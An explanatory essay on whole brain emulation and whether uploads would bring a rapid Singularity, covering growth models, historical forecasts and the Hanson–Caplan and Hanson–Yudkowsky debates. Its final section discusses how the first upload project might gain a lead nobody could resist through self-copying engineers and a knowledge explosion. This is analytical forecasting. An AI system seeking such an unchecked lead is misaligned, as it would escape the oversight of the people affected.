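# Would uploading human minds bring a sudden Singularity? The arguments, the doubts and how to plan

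## What do uploading, the Singularity and a rapid transition mean?

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the running program would behave as that person would. The running program is called an upload, or an "em" by Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about the idea since the 1990s. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but some economists, philosophers and futurists argue that the first uploads would transform the world within years or even months. They often call this change a "Singularity". That word has at least three meanings, so people who expect a "rapid" transition may have quite different events in mind.

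### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University, splits uploading into three capabilities: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer.

Present methods of scanning a brain are used after death and destroy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories scan the brains of small animals and tiny samples of human tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure and cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick. They then image the sections, usually with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another).

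To turn the images into a model, software first aligns the sections and follows each neuron from one to the next, and human proofreaders correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. The map alone can't be run as a simulation, so the modellers must also work out what type of cell each neuron is, how strongly each synapse acts, and what rule determines how each part changes state when signals arrive. Many of these quantities can't be determined from anatomy alone, so Zanichelli and colleagues add a step before the scan, in which researchers record activity in the living brain. The recordings help to set the model's parameters and are later used to check its behaviour.

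To run the model, a computer needs enough memory to hold the state of every part and enough processing power to keep updating them all. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Depending on the hardware, the model could run slower than the original brain or many times faster. Anyone with the file and a second machine could start a second copy.

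None of these steps requires a theory of how thinking works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. Suppose everyone who understood the tax rules in a company's old payroll program has retired. An engineer who knows what each basic instruction does can still make a new computer carry out the same instructions, and the program will go on calculating the payroll correctly. In a brain, small units such as synapses and cells play the role of instructions. Hanson reasoned that if the model of each unit is good enough, the whole model should respond to the world roughly as the original brain did, even if its builders don't know why.

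Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a hypothesis and qualify it. Researchers would still need some understanding of brain function to know which data to collect and to tell whether an emulation was working. The porting comparison also depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering to behaviour. Computers have such a level, so an emulator for an old computer can ignore the electric currents in its chips and copy only the logic operations. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and predicting their large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to resemble turbulence in this respect.

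They also distinguish emulation from simulation mathematically. Suppose a system has an internal state x(t), which changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) when the system receives input I, and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system *simulates* the first if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if its states also change by the same rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would match its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a copy that stays within the range of what the original might have done.

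Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or say that it could not.

### Why behaviour is enough for the economic argument

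Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would have experiences or only act as though it did. They also disagree about whether the original person would survive as the upload or the upload would be somebody new with that person's memories.

The economic argument doesn't depend on whether an upload would be conscious or the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal identity as criteria for success, but they also list a separate one, that the emulation can fill a social role, for example by performing all the tasks of some normally human job. They see no need for strong metaphysical assumptions up to that point. Hanson's example of an upload at work is a contract lawyer. If her contracts were as good as a human lawyer's and she charged less, other lawyers' fees would come under pressure whether or not she was conscious. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*,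 a philosopher's analysis of machine intelligence generally, similarly measures intelligence purely by what a system does. He points out that machines whose outputs looked superintelligent would transform the world even if they had no inner life.

Behaving like a person is still a demanding standard. The lawyer has to learn new law, handle cases unlike any she met before the scan, respond to pay and deadlines roughly as people do, and stay sane. Hanson expected that models that were not quite good enough, for example because they got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would probably go mad. The difference between emulation and simulation matters commercially because much of what employers pay for is sensible behaviour in situations that no earlier record covers.

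What people *believe* about consciousness and identity could affect events too. Someone who thinks scanning is death will not volunteer, and legislators who think uploads can suffer might restrict copying. Hanson reasonably answers the concern about volunteers by noting that one capable, willing person can be copied many times. He thought even a very small number of volunteers would lead to uploads displacing other workers, though more slowly.

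### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The statistician Good (1965) introduced the oldest of the three ideas, the intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than any human could. Since humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, the machine it designed would be better than itself. That successor could then design a still better one, and so on. Chalmers takes this loop to be the core sense of "singularity", although he credits the word to Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1983 article.

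Good's argument predicts a sequence of better machines but gives no timetable. If each improvement were much harder to find than the last, the explosion could be slow. Chalmers therefore distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", whose timing can be calculated. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers themselves run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ... adds up to four, so speed would become infinite within four years. Physics rules that out, but the arithmetic explains why "singularity", a mathematical term for a point where a quantity grows without limit, seemed to fit.

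An upload would not at first count as Good's machine, because an emulation can only do what the scanned brain could do, perhaps faster. Uploads might still start the loop of self-improvement if enough of them worked on better computers or better minds.

The second meaning of "Singularity" is a point beyond which we cannot predict the future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years. He accepted Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence, but used "Singularity" for its effect on prediction, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had met this problem first. They had once placed unimaginable futures millions of years away, and now found "an opaque wall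 across the future" much closer. He expected prediction to fail because superhuman minds would make the world differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a jump in the rate of economic growth. Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for growth to become explosive, and his later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), describes the historical pattern. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. After farming spread, the doubling time fell to about 900 years, and after the Industrial Revolution world output doubled about every 15 years. Each of these changes was a singularity in this sense, and there could be another. Hanson says a jump of similar size would have the economy doubling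 every week to every month. That looks a little fast on his own figures, because the earlier changes sped growth up by factors of about 250 and 60, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives roughly three weeks and three months.

Growth of this kind does not require minds smarter than ours. Hanson suggests it could come from machine workers about as capable as people, whose numbers can grow as fast as factories can build computers. An intelligence explosion could also happen without a jump in growth, if the owners of an ultraintelligent machine kept it out of the economy.

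### Can anyone forecast past it?

Vinge and Hanson use different terms, and they also disagree about forecasting. Vinge defines the Singularity as the point where forecasting breaks down. Hanson opened his 1994 essay by writing that most of the future fades into a fog of possibilities, but that an upload transition was "more like a crack of dawn than a fog", and that he could see it more clearly than the years leading up to it.

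His reason was that uploads would be people, with human motives and abilities. The differences would be the cost of making another worker and how fast that worker can run. Economists have well-tested ideas about what happens when something valuable becomes cheap to produce, and they can apply them here without having to understand an alien mind.

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind, which removes part of the disagreement. "Weak" superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running at high speed. "Strong" superhumanity is a qualitatively better mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never have one human insight. His best guesses about life after the Singularity come from thinking about the strong kind, whereas the first uploads would be the weak kind.

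Vinge and Hanson debated the Singularity in 1998. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. When pressed, Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that once superhuman minds exist, progress will differ in kind from earlier progress and be harder to know about, though his intuition still favoured the strong version. He also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list where the debate continued, Hanson found little to object to in the milder wording and turned to timing.

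Hanson seems to have the better case for unmodified uploads, but his forecast covers only a limited period. It assumes that uploads arrive before anyone can write software with human-level intelligence, and he says it ends once people learn to write such software or to redesign uploaded minds substantially. He thought this period might last a long time "at least subjectively", meaning as fast uploads experience it, but it could be short in calendar time.

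Hanson's essay describes what would follow from uploads but doesn't say when they will come, so a reader could accept all of it and still be surprised by their arrival.

### Three ways to be rapid

A transition can be fast in at least three ways. It can come with little *warning*, the time between when well-informed outsiders could tell that uploads were close and when uploads start to matter. It can bring fast *growth*, measured by how long world output takes to double. Or it can give one group a large *lead*, measured by how long the next group needs to match what the first can already do.

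The amount of warning before a Singularity is easily confused with the pace of change after it. Vinge made a claim about warning when he expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved. He was considering pace when he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. Evidence that the event would come as a surprise is not evidence that rapid change would follow, or the reverse.

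The first upload could arrive without warning, yet leave economic growth ordinary and give its makers only a tiny lead. Suppose a laboratory in Lisbon switches on the first upload thirty years earlier than even its own staff had expected. The upload needs a warehouse full of computers and costs more per hour than a team of surgeons, so it barely affects the economy. Because the laboratory publishes its method at once, five rivals have uploads of their own by the summer.

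In another version of the story, the public has followed the work for twenty years, through emulated mice and then monkeys, so everyone sees the change coming. Dozens of firms start their first uploads in the same spring as Lisbon, and none is far ahead. The uploads are cheap, firms copy them by the million, and world output is soon doubling every few months.

Or suppose that Lisbon announces its date ten years in advance and keeps to it. Its uploads cost about as much as the people they replace, so growth doesn't change. But Lisbon has the only working scanner, and its nearest rival needs eight years to build one.

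## Why might uploads make the economy grow much faster?

The supply of machines can grow much faster than the supply of trained people. Hanson (2012) said in a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than with 500, so a shortage of people holds the economy back. Uploads could end this shortage, because once an upload had learned a job, people could copy her onto as many computers as factories could supply.

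### Copying a contract lawyer

Hanson set out the economics in 1994, assuming that AI is very hard. If programmers can't write software with human abilities, human labour stays scarce even when computers are very powerful, and most wealth still consists of people's ability to work. He based the assumption on his impression from nine years in AI research, and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. The assumption looks much weaker now. But the rest of the argument requires only a machine that can do a person's whole job, and Hanson later applied it to programmed AI as well.

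Hanson next argued that uploads would be productive workers. Even with crude artificial eyes and fingers, an upload could write novels or do mathematics, and with a better body she could do most other jobs. Investors could therefore make a lot of money by paying for uploads, and he expected large numbers of uploads as soon as they became profitable.

Someone might offer to lend Hanson's contract lawyer the price of a second computer so that she can copy herself. The copy would start with no job or possessions and would owe the loan. The lawyer might reasonably agree if she thought the copy could repay the loan out of her own fees and still have a life worth living. Once the copy is working, she can make the same calculation, and so can every later copy. They all compete for clients, so fees fall. Copying stops when fees are so low that no upload in the trade is willing to make another copy.

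The outcome would be the same even if most uploads refused to be copied, as long as the willing ones were too numerous to agree to keep fees high. A large share of all contract lawyers might be copies of one woman.

Uploads might hold wages up by refusing to make copies that would have to live badly. Hanson expected that refusal to matter less and less, because the uploads willing to work for the lowest wages would make the most copies and would soon be most of the population. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people. Wages would end up close to subsistence, which for an upload means the cost of hardware, power and repairs. Hanson still expected uploads to keep whatever comforts made them more productive, though they would give up the rest.

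If no upload knew a trade, investors could pay for one to learn it and then copy the trained worker. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson thought his conclusions held whether uploads were free but in debt or were somebody's property. An owner would have the same reason as a lender to keep making copies as long as each one earned more than it cost.

Total wealth would rise while wages fell. Nobody would finance a copy unless it produced more than it cost, so each copy would add to total output. The gains would go to people who own what labour works with, such as land and company shares, and to people who have lent money to uploads. Hanson concluded that an ordinary person with a typical mix of such assets could stop working and keep getting richer. A person with only her labour to sell could not, so he urged people to diversify.

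### How fast would the copying go?

Hanson's essay gives no prices, but invented ones can show how the mechanism works. Suppose a computer that can run one upload at human speed costs $50,000. The upload earns $110,000 a year drafting contracts and spends $10,000 on power, repairs and rent. The remaining $100,000 buys two more computers a year. If the upload's backers reinvest all of it, the number of uploads grows at a rate of 200% a year. The new copies' earnings are reinvested too, so the number doubles about every four months. One upload could become a million in just under seven years.

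That pace can't last, because the copies drive down their own wages. Once the yearly fee falls to $15,000, each upload nets only $5,000, or 10% of the price of a computer. The population then takes about seven years to double.

Cheaper hardware would speed up population growth again. If the computer's price also fell, to $5,000, an upload netting $5,000 a year could pay for one new copy annually, and the population would double in about eight months. But falling prices also give investors a reason to wait. In a model that Hanson published in 1998, a computer is worth buying only if its yearly return covers the interest rate plus the rate at which computers lose value. With interest at 10% and prices halving every two years, the $50,000 computer would have to net about $22,000 a year, so investors would stop buying long before its net income fell to $5,000.

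The cost of land and energy could slow the copying even if wages and hardware stayed the same. Suppose that uploads crowd into the few places with plentiful electricity, and each pays landlords and power companies an extra $60,000 a year. An upload who would have netted $100,000 a year then nets $40,000, so the population doubles in ten months instead of four.

A shortage of factories would limit growth however profitable uploads are. Suppose the backers of 100,000 uploads have $10 billion a year to reinvest and want 200,000 new computers, but factories can make only 20,000. The upload population can grow by only 20% that year, and buyers will bid the price of a computer up towards $500,000. That price creates a very strong incentive to build more factories. From then on, the population can grow only as fast as factories can produce more factories.

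### Turning computers into labour

An economy doesn't necessarily grow as fast as its upload population, since a thousand lawyers don't produce a thousand times as much as one. In his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson worked out the effect on total output by changing one part of a standard growth model. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, later described the change as letting labour "be built like capital".

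The model's main equation is Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where Y is the rate of output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. In most growth models, L grows only as fast as the human population. Hanson instead wrote L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can replace people. Investors can buy more U whenever it is profitable.

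He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. With those values, doubling labour alone raises output by about 19% and cuts the wage per worker by about 41%, because each worker has less equipment. These figures illustrate the 1994 essay's conclusion that total output rises while each worker earns less. Because the three exponents add up to less than one, doubling every input would less than double output.

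While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Eventually computers become cheap enough that a machine worker is as good an investment as an ordinary computer. Investors then start buying machine workers in large numbers, and wages fall about as fast as computer prices.

Hanson assumed that the human population grew by 1.5% a year, general technology improved by 1% a year, and computer prices halved every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Without machine workers, the economy in his model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, computer prices affect the whole labour input as well as ordinary computers, so the weight on those prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Investors can also expand labour along with everything else, so diminishing returns are weaker. The growth rate becomes (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347)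 ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

The result depends heavily on how fast computer prices keep falling. The first row of the table shows Hanson's case, and the other rows use his equation with slower price declines.

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 45% a year | 18 months |
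| 4 years | 25% a year | 2.8 years |
| 10 years | 12% a year | 5.6 years |
| Prices stay constant | 4.3% a year | 16 years |

If hardware stopped getting cheaper, an economy full of machine workers would eventually grow at about the rate Hanson started from. Growth could surge first if uploads arrived when computers were already cheap, but the surge would fade as diminishing returns set in.

Other changes to the model can shorten or lengthen the doubling time. When Hanson raised the three exponents by a fifth, which weakens diminishing returns, output doubled in less than six months. When he assumed that customers would always want some services from real humans, the doubling time rose from 18 months to 27. He also let technology improve with experience, so that producing more makes later production cheaper. In that version, even a tiny shift of work from people to machines cut the doubling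 time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger shift made growth accelerate without limit. The model can show that very fast growth is consistent with ordinary economics, but it is too sensitive to its assumptions to predict the growth rate.

Hanson called his main estimates conservative, chiefly because he kept technology improving at a fixed rate however fast the economy grew. But they are not conservative in one respect, because the model assumes that new capital of every kind is ready for use at once and never wears out. That may not matter much if the economy doubles every 18 months, but it matters a great deal to the claim that the economy could double in one month, since few factories are built that quickly.

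In the simplest version, machines also switch abruptly from taking almost no human jobs to taking any of them. Hanson checked this by ranking jobs from the smallest human advantage to the largest and having computers take them over in that order. The takeover was still quick. He assumed that the human advantage is three times larger in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

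Uploads could make the change more abrupt. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compared human jobs to land and machine ability to a rising sea. The sea covers a steady slope gradually, but a small rise floods a whole plateau. He expected uploads to meet a plateau because an emulated brain should be about as good as a human one at most tasks, so it would become worth using for most of them at about the same time.

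### The forecast from past eras

Hanson's best-known estimate, that the economy would double every week to every month, comes from history rather than from his growth model. It assumes that the next jump will speed up growth by 60 to 250 times, as the arrival of farming and industry did. He also guessed that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from the old trend. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold.

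The forecast is based on 54 estimates of world output covering two million years, which Hanson (1998) presented in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates, on the grounds that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson then replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetics. He had only two estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some time later.

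He fitted two curves to these data, and they matched almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. Under the first curve, the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Under the second, which he preferred, it was between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The second curve also implied that the industrial economy's true doubling time is about six years, which is faster than world output has ever grown, and that the world was still partway through a slow shift towards that rate.

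Hanson's summaries also varied. In a June 1998 mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 he was writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. His 1998 paper on machine intelligence cited a median projection that output would be doubling every one to two years from around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and that date has passed without any such jump.

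This argument rests on only two jumps, which is a very small sample. Hanson got a third by adding the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years, which isn't economic growth. Two cases can't establish how large such jumps usually are, or even that there is a usual size. They also provide little evidence about when the next one is due. Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. If the industrial era were to last as many doublings as hunting or farming did, a new era would be overdue. If it were to last sixteen, as the brain era did, the next transition would come around 2075.

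An analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reads the same history differently: growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, with no need for separate eras. Hanson had tested a smooth curve of this kind and found that it fitted worse, with an average error of 10%, and that it predicted infinite output in 2004. But the evidence may be too poor to settle the matter. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had built such a model thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than informal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found it unclear whether forecasters should rely more on the very long record of acceleration or on the slower growth of recent decades.

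*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* goes further and questions whether extrapolating from past eras can tell us anything here. Hanson's answer, in IEEE Spectrum, was that expecting every past pattern to continue would be foolish, but so would ignoring the patterns we have. That seems right. The past shows that the world economy's growth rate can rise by a factor of 60 or more, so nobody should dismiss another large jump as impossible, but it gives very little support to any particular number of weeks.

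### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel prizewinning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic statistics that computers were already pushing the economy towards explosive growth. He argued that such growth depends on how easily information can replace what he called conventional "stuff", meaning labour, energy and natural resources. He pointed out that people may love their phones but can't eat what the phones produce.

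The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers shift from one thing to another when relative prices change. If the price of information halves and people buy 30% more of it, they spend 35% less on information than before. Substitution is then inelastic (below one). As information gets cheaper still, its share of spending shrinks, and growth comes to depend on whatever is improving slowly. If people instead bought three times as much, information would take a growing share of spending and raise the whole economy's growth rate. Nordhaus showed that growth without limit requires elastic substitution in production. Elastic consumer demand can raise growth only to the rate of improvement in the fastest-improving industry.

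To test consumer demand, he compared changes in price with changes in spending for 89 kinds of goods and services that Americans bought from 1929 to 2012. Over the whole period, spending tended to rise where prices rose and fall where they fell. Demand was therefore inelastic, and information was not coming to dominate consumer spending as it got cheaper.

Nordhaus also looked for signs of a Singularity in production. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of his paper, productivity growth should speed up as a Singularity approaches, but it had been slowing down. The share of income going to owners of capital should also climb towards 100%, but by Hanson's account wages still took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries in 2008. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100 in the summary's interpretation.

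These tests are good evidence that ordinary computers were not causing an explosion up to the 2010s, but they are much weaker evidence about uploads. Nordhaus counted labour among the scarce inputs that information can't easily replace, and uploads would replace it. In Hanson's simplest model, the statistics look normal until machine workers become worth buying. Nordhaus wrote that if computers could do anything humans can do, productivity would probably accelerate greatly, which is close to Hanson's claim. But energy and natural resources would still be on Nordhaus's list of scarce inputs. Hanson's equation assumes an elasticity of exactly one, which means that more labour can always make up for a lack of something else, though less and less efficiently. With a lower elasticity, the scarcest resource would eventually limit growth however many uploads there were.

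### Zoning, steel and slow customers

Hanson himself had made a version of this objection in a 1998 essay on explosive growth. He noted that nearly all production needs many inputs at once, including raw materials, energy, specialised machines and regulatory approval, so improving one soon stops helping if the others lag behind. Even free electricity generation would change little at first, he wrote, because customers pay mostly for delivery. He argued that a technology could quickly produce explosive growth only if it raised the return on almost every kind of investment, including the worst project that still gets funded, and he knew of no technology that had done so.

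Uploads are a better candidate than most technologies for speeding up growth. Wages are the largest cost in a modern economy, and Hanson argued that much of the remaining income reflects earlier labour. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of US output.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, Hanson tried to show that physical production could keep up. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex, that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, variety and value to the ones they contain. He also described 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five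 weeks. Hanson used a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib. He thought hundreds of bottlenecks stood between a self-copying printer and an economy that doubles every month. Zoning rules might be enough to prevent such growth. Land and natural resources would run short, and if uploads were bad at any essential task, everybody would have to wait for ordinary humans to do it. He wrote that he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. A few days later, again on Econlib (2016), he added that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI.

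Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay those changes, but people overcame them. He accepted that regulation would delay an upload economy, and said that his book was about what would happen afterwards. He also doubted that every government would hold out, since a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. A city that produced a thousandth of the world's output and doubled its production every year would match today's world economy in ten years. But it would need to buy steel and chips, and its suppliers might still be doubling their output only every 15 years.

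Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that an economy doubling every month has to get past "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He gave monthly doubling less than a one-in-a-million chance even if uploads arrived, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree.

A one-in-a-million chance of a large jump in growth is hard to defend when at least two have happened before. But Caplan has the better argument about monthly doubling. A machine shop that copies its own machines in a month still buys its metal, electricity and electronic parts from outside. For the whole economy to double in a month, mines, power stations and chip factories have to double too, and today many of those take years to build. Hanson's evidence shows that some parts of the economy can reproduce quickly, but the slowest essential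 part limits how fast the whole economy can grow. Caplan's bottlenecks are much less of an obstacle to a slower doubling time, such as five years. That would still be growth of about 14% a year, around three times the rate implied by Hanson's 15-year doubling time.

Adoption could also be slow, because even firms that can afford uploads may not know what to do with them. Hanson granted much of this in 1994. He noted that people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and that the first uploads would be working with ordinary humans, in firms and on machinery designed for human speeds, so running uploads very fast would often not be worth the extra hardware. In his 1998 essay he added that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even widely useful technologies like the computer. But he expected the problem to shrink as uploads multiplied, because groups made up entirely of uploads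 could speed up together without waiting for human colleagues. He also expected competition between them to be fiercer than it is today. Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* quotes the book's claim that an upload economy would replace inefficient practices more aggressively and more easily.

Fast uploads could shorten meetings, planning and legal disputes among themselves, but they couldn't make concrete set sooner or human regulators read faster. So this reply is strongest for industries such as software and design, and weakest for construction, which everything else would depend on.

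### Who would the growth be for?

A reader of Caplan's first review asked what uploads would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For uploads, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications. The economy could therefore keep doubling its output mainly by making more uploads and the equipment to run them.

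Alexander found that prospect disturbing. He enjoyed the book and mostly accepted its account of what cheap uploads would do, though he doubted that they would arrive before AI. He worried most that employers would not leave uploads human for long. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to exactly the right part of an upload's brain, without side effects on a body, and could control what the upload found rewarding. Uploads would then never want to think about anything but their work. He imagined this ending in an economy where automated banks lend to automated companies that make goods for other automated companies. Such an economy could grow tremendously fast without benefiting anybody.

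Alexander also doubted that anyone could forecast a distant society in so much detail. Hanson had cited the engineer John Watkins's 1900 predictions about life a century later as a success. Alexander judged only eight of the 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins had expected, for example, strawberries as large as apples and the disappearance of the letters C, X and Q.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human habits survive in productive people because they are useful. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities a focused one misses, and that friendships and love affairs help people work together. He conceded that he could promise nothing about the long run, but doubted that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early years.

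Caplan had a similar disagreement with Hanson, because he expected investors to copy the most docile and robot-like people. When Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of the book, Caplan judged it 80% wrong. Hanson reviewed the same list in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, and put the figure at 63%, or 31% without the disputes about how robot-like uploads would be. Hanson asked Caplan to name any real workers who were both robot-like and unusually productive.

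Employers would alter uploads, or choose docile ones, only if doing so made the uploads more productive or cheaper to run. Either would increase the return on each new copy, so neither critic's view of upload psychology is a reason to expect slower growth.

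## Could the first uploads give one project a decisive lead?

Fast growth would not necessarily put any one group in charge. Hanson expects many competing groups to own uploads, but other writers think the first project with cheap uploads might gain a decisive lead, one so large that nobody could resist the project.

The fullest argument about this took place in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson shared at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's research institute, wrote guest posts and long comments. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in a machine's power.

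Most of the argument concerned AI written by programmers. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single such AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. Hanson brought in uploads because they were the kind of machine intelligence he understood best.

### Why Hanson expected a short lead

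Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" argues that exclusive rights to an upload that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success might be worth its cost to society. But he doubted that anyone who controlled a trillion dollars would believe the engineers. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars, and most of them to fail within a decade. The others would learn from their failures what to avoid.

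Eventually one project would produce an upload that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would attract enormous investment to rival projects. If there were many different ways to emulate a brain, those rivals might have to start again before they could copy the winner. Hanson couldn't imagine that many ways, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

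Hanson also thought that the first upload would probably cost too much to sell. The leading project would look for shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the upload stayed sane. He expected these shortcuts to cut the cost by several factors of ten before further savings became hard to find. Some project would start selling once its uploads cost well below the wages of a profession, even if selling risked more leaks. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept the product. Three different teams might be the first to make an upload, the first to sell one and the first to make them very cheap.

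Hanson's other evidence was historical. Early humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely. He said in 2011 that when farming spread, about half the change came from farmers taking new land and half from neighbours who copied or married them. Britain gained a great deal from starting the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world. Hanson thought leads had shrunk because knowledge had become easier to copy. A laboratory can gain a rival's knowledge by hiring away an engineer, while chimpanzees can't learn language by watching people.

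Three cases are too few to establish a trend. The one-year figure also rests on a guess about how many ways there are to emulate a brain. Even if Hanson was right about the year, the leader might do a great deal in that time.

### Copying the engineers

Shulman replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of engineers, who by the time it succeeded would know its design better than anyone else. Once running an upload cost less than an engineer's salary, the project could scan some of those engineers and copy them instead of hiring more. An upload running at high speed could study an unfamiliar subject in a few days and then be duplicated, so the project would be limited by its supply of computers rather than experts.

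Shulman described the resulting loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and uploads have spent on improving emulation. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing available to the project. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project has h × e researchers at work, so its knowledge grows at the rate

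ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e(s) means that efficiency depends on how much the project has learned. As it learns more, the same computers can run more researchers, and they add to the stock faster.

Shulman didn't specify e(s), but he argued that steady doubling requires a very particular relationship between e and s. If efficiency rose more slowly than this, progress would become very slow, but ten times the hardware would bring an immediate explosion.

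Suppose e = k × s^a, so that 1% more knowledge raises efficiency by about a%. Let T be the number of years the first uploads would take to double the stock of knowledge if they never became more efficient. T equals s/(h × e), using the starting values. Suppose also that 3,000 engineers spent ten years making uploads cheap, for a total of 30,000 researcher-years. If the project has enough hardware to run 3,000 uploads, T is ten years. If it has ten times as much, T is one year.

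| Value of a | 3,000 uploads at the start (T = 10 years) | 30,000 uploads at the start (T = 1 year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Knowledge grows 2.25-fold in ten years | Knowledge grows 36-fold in ten years |
| 1 | Knowledge doubles every 6.9 years | Knowledge doubles every 8 months |
| 1.5 | Knowledge becomes infinite after 20 years | Knowledge becomes infinite after 2 years |

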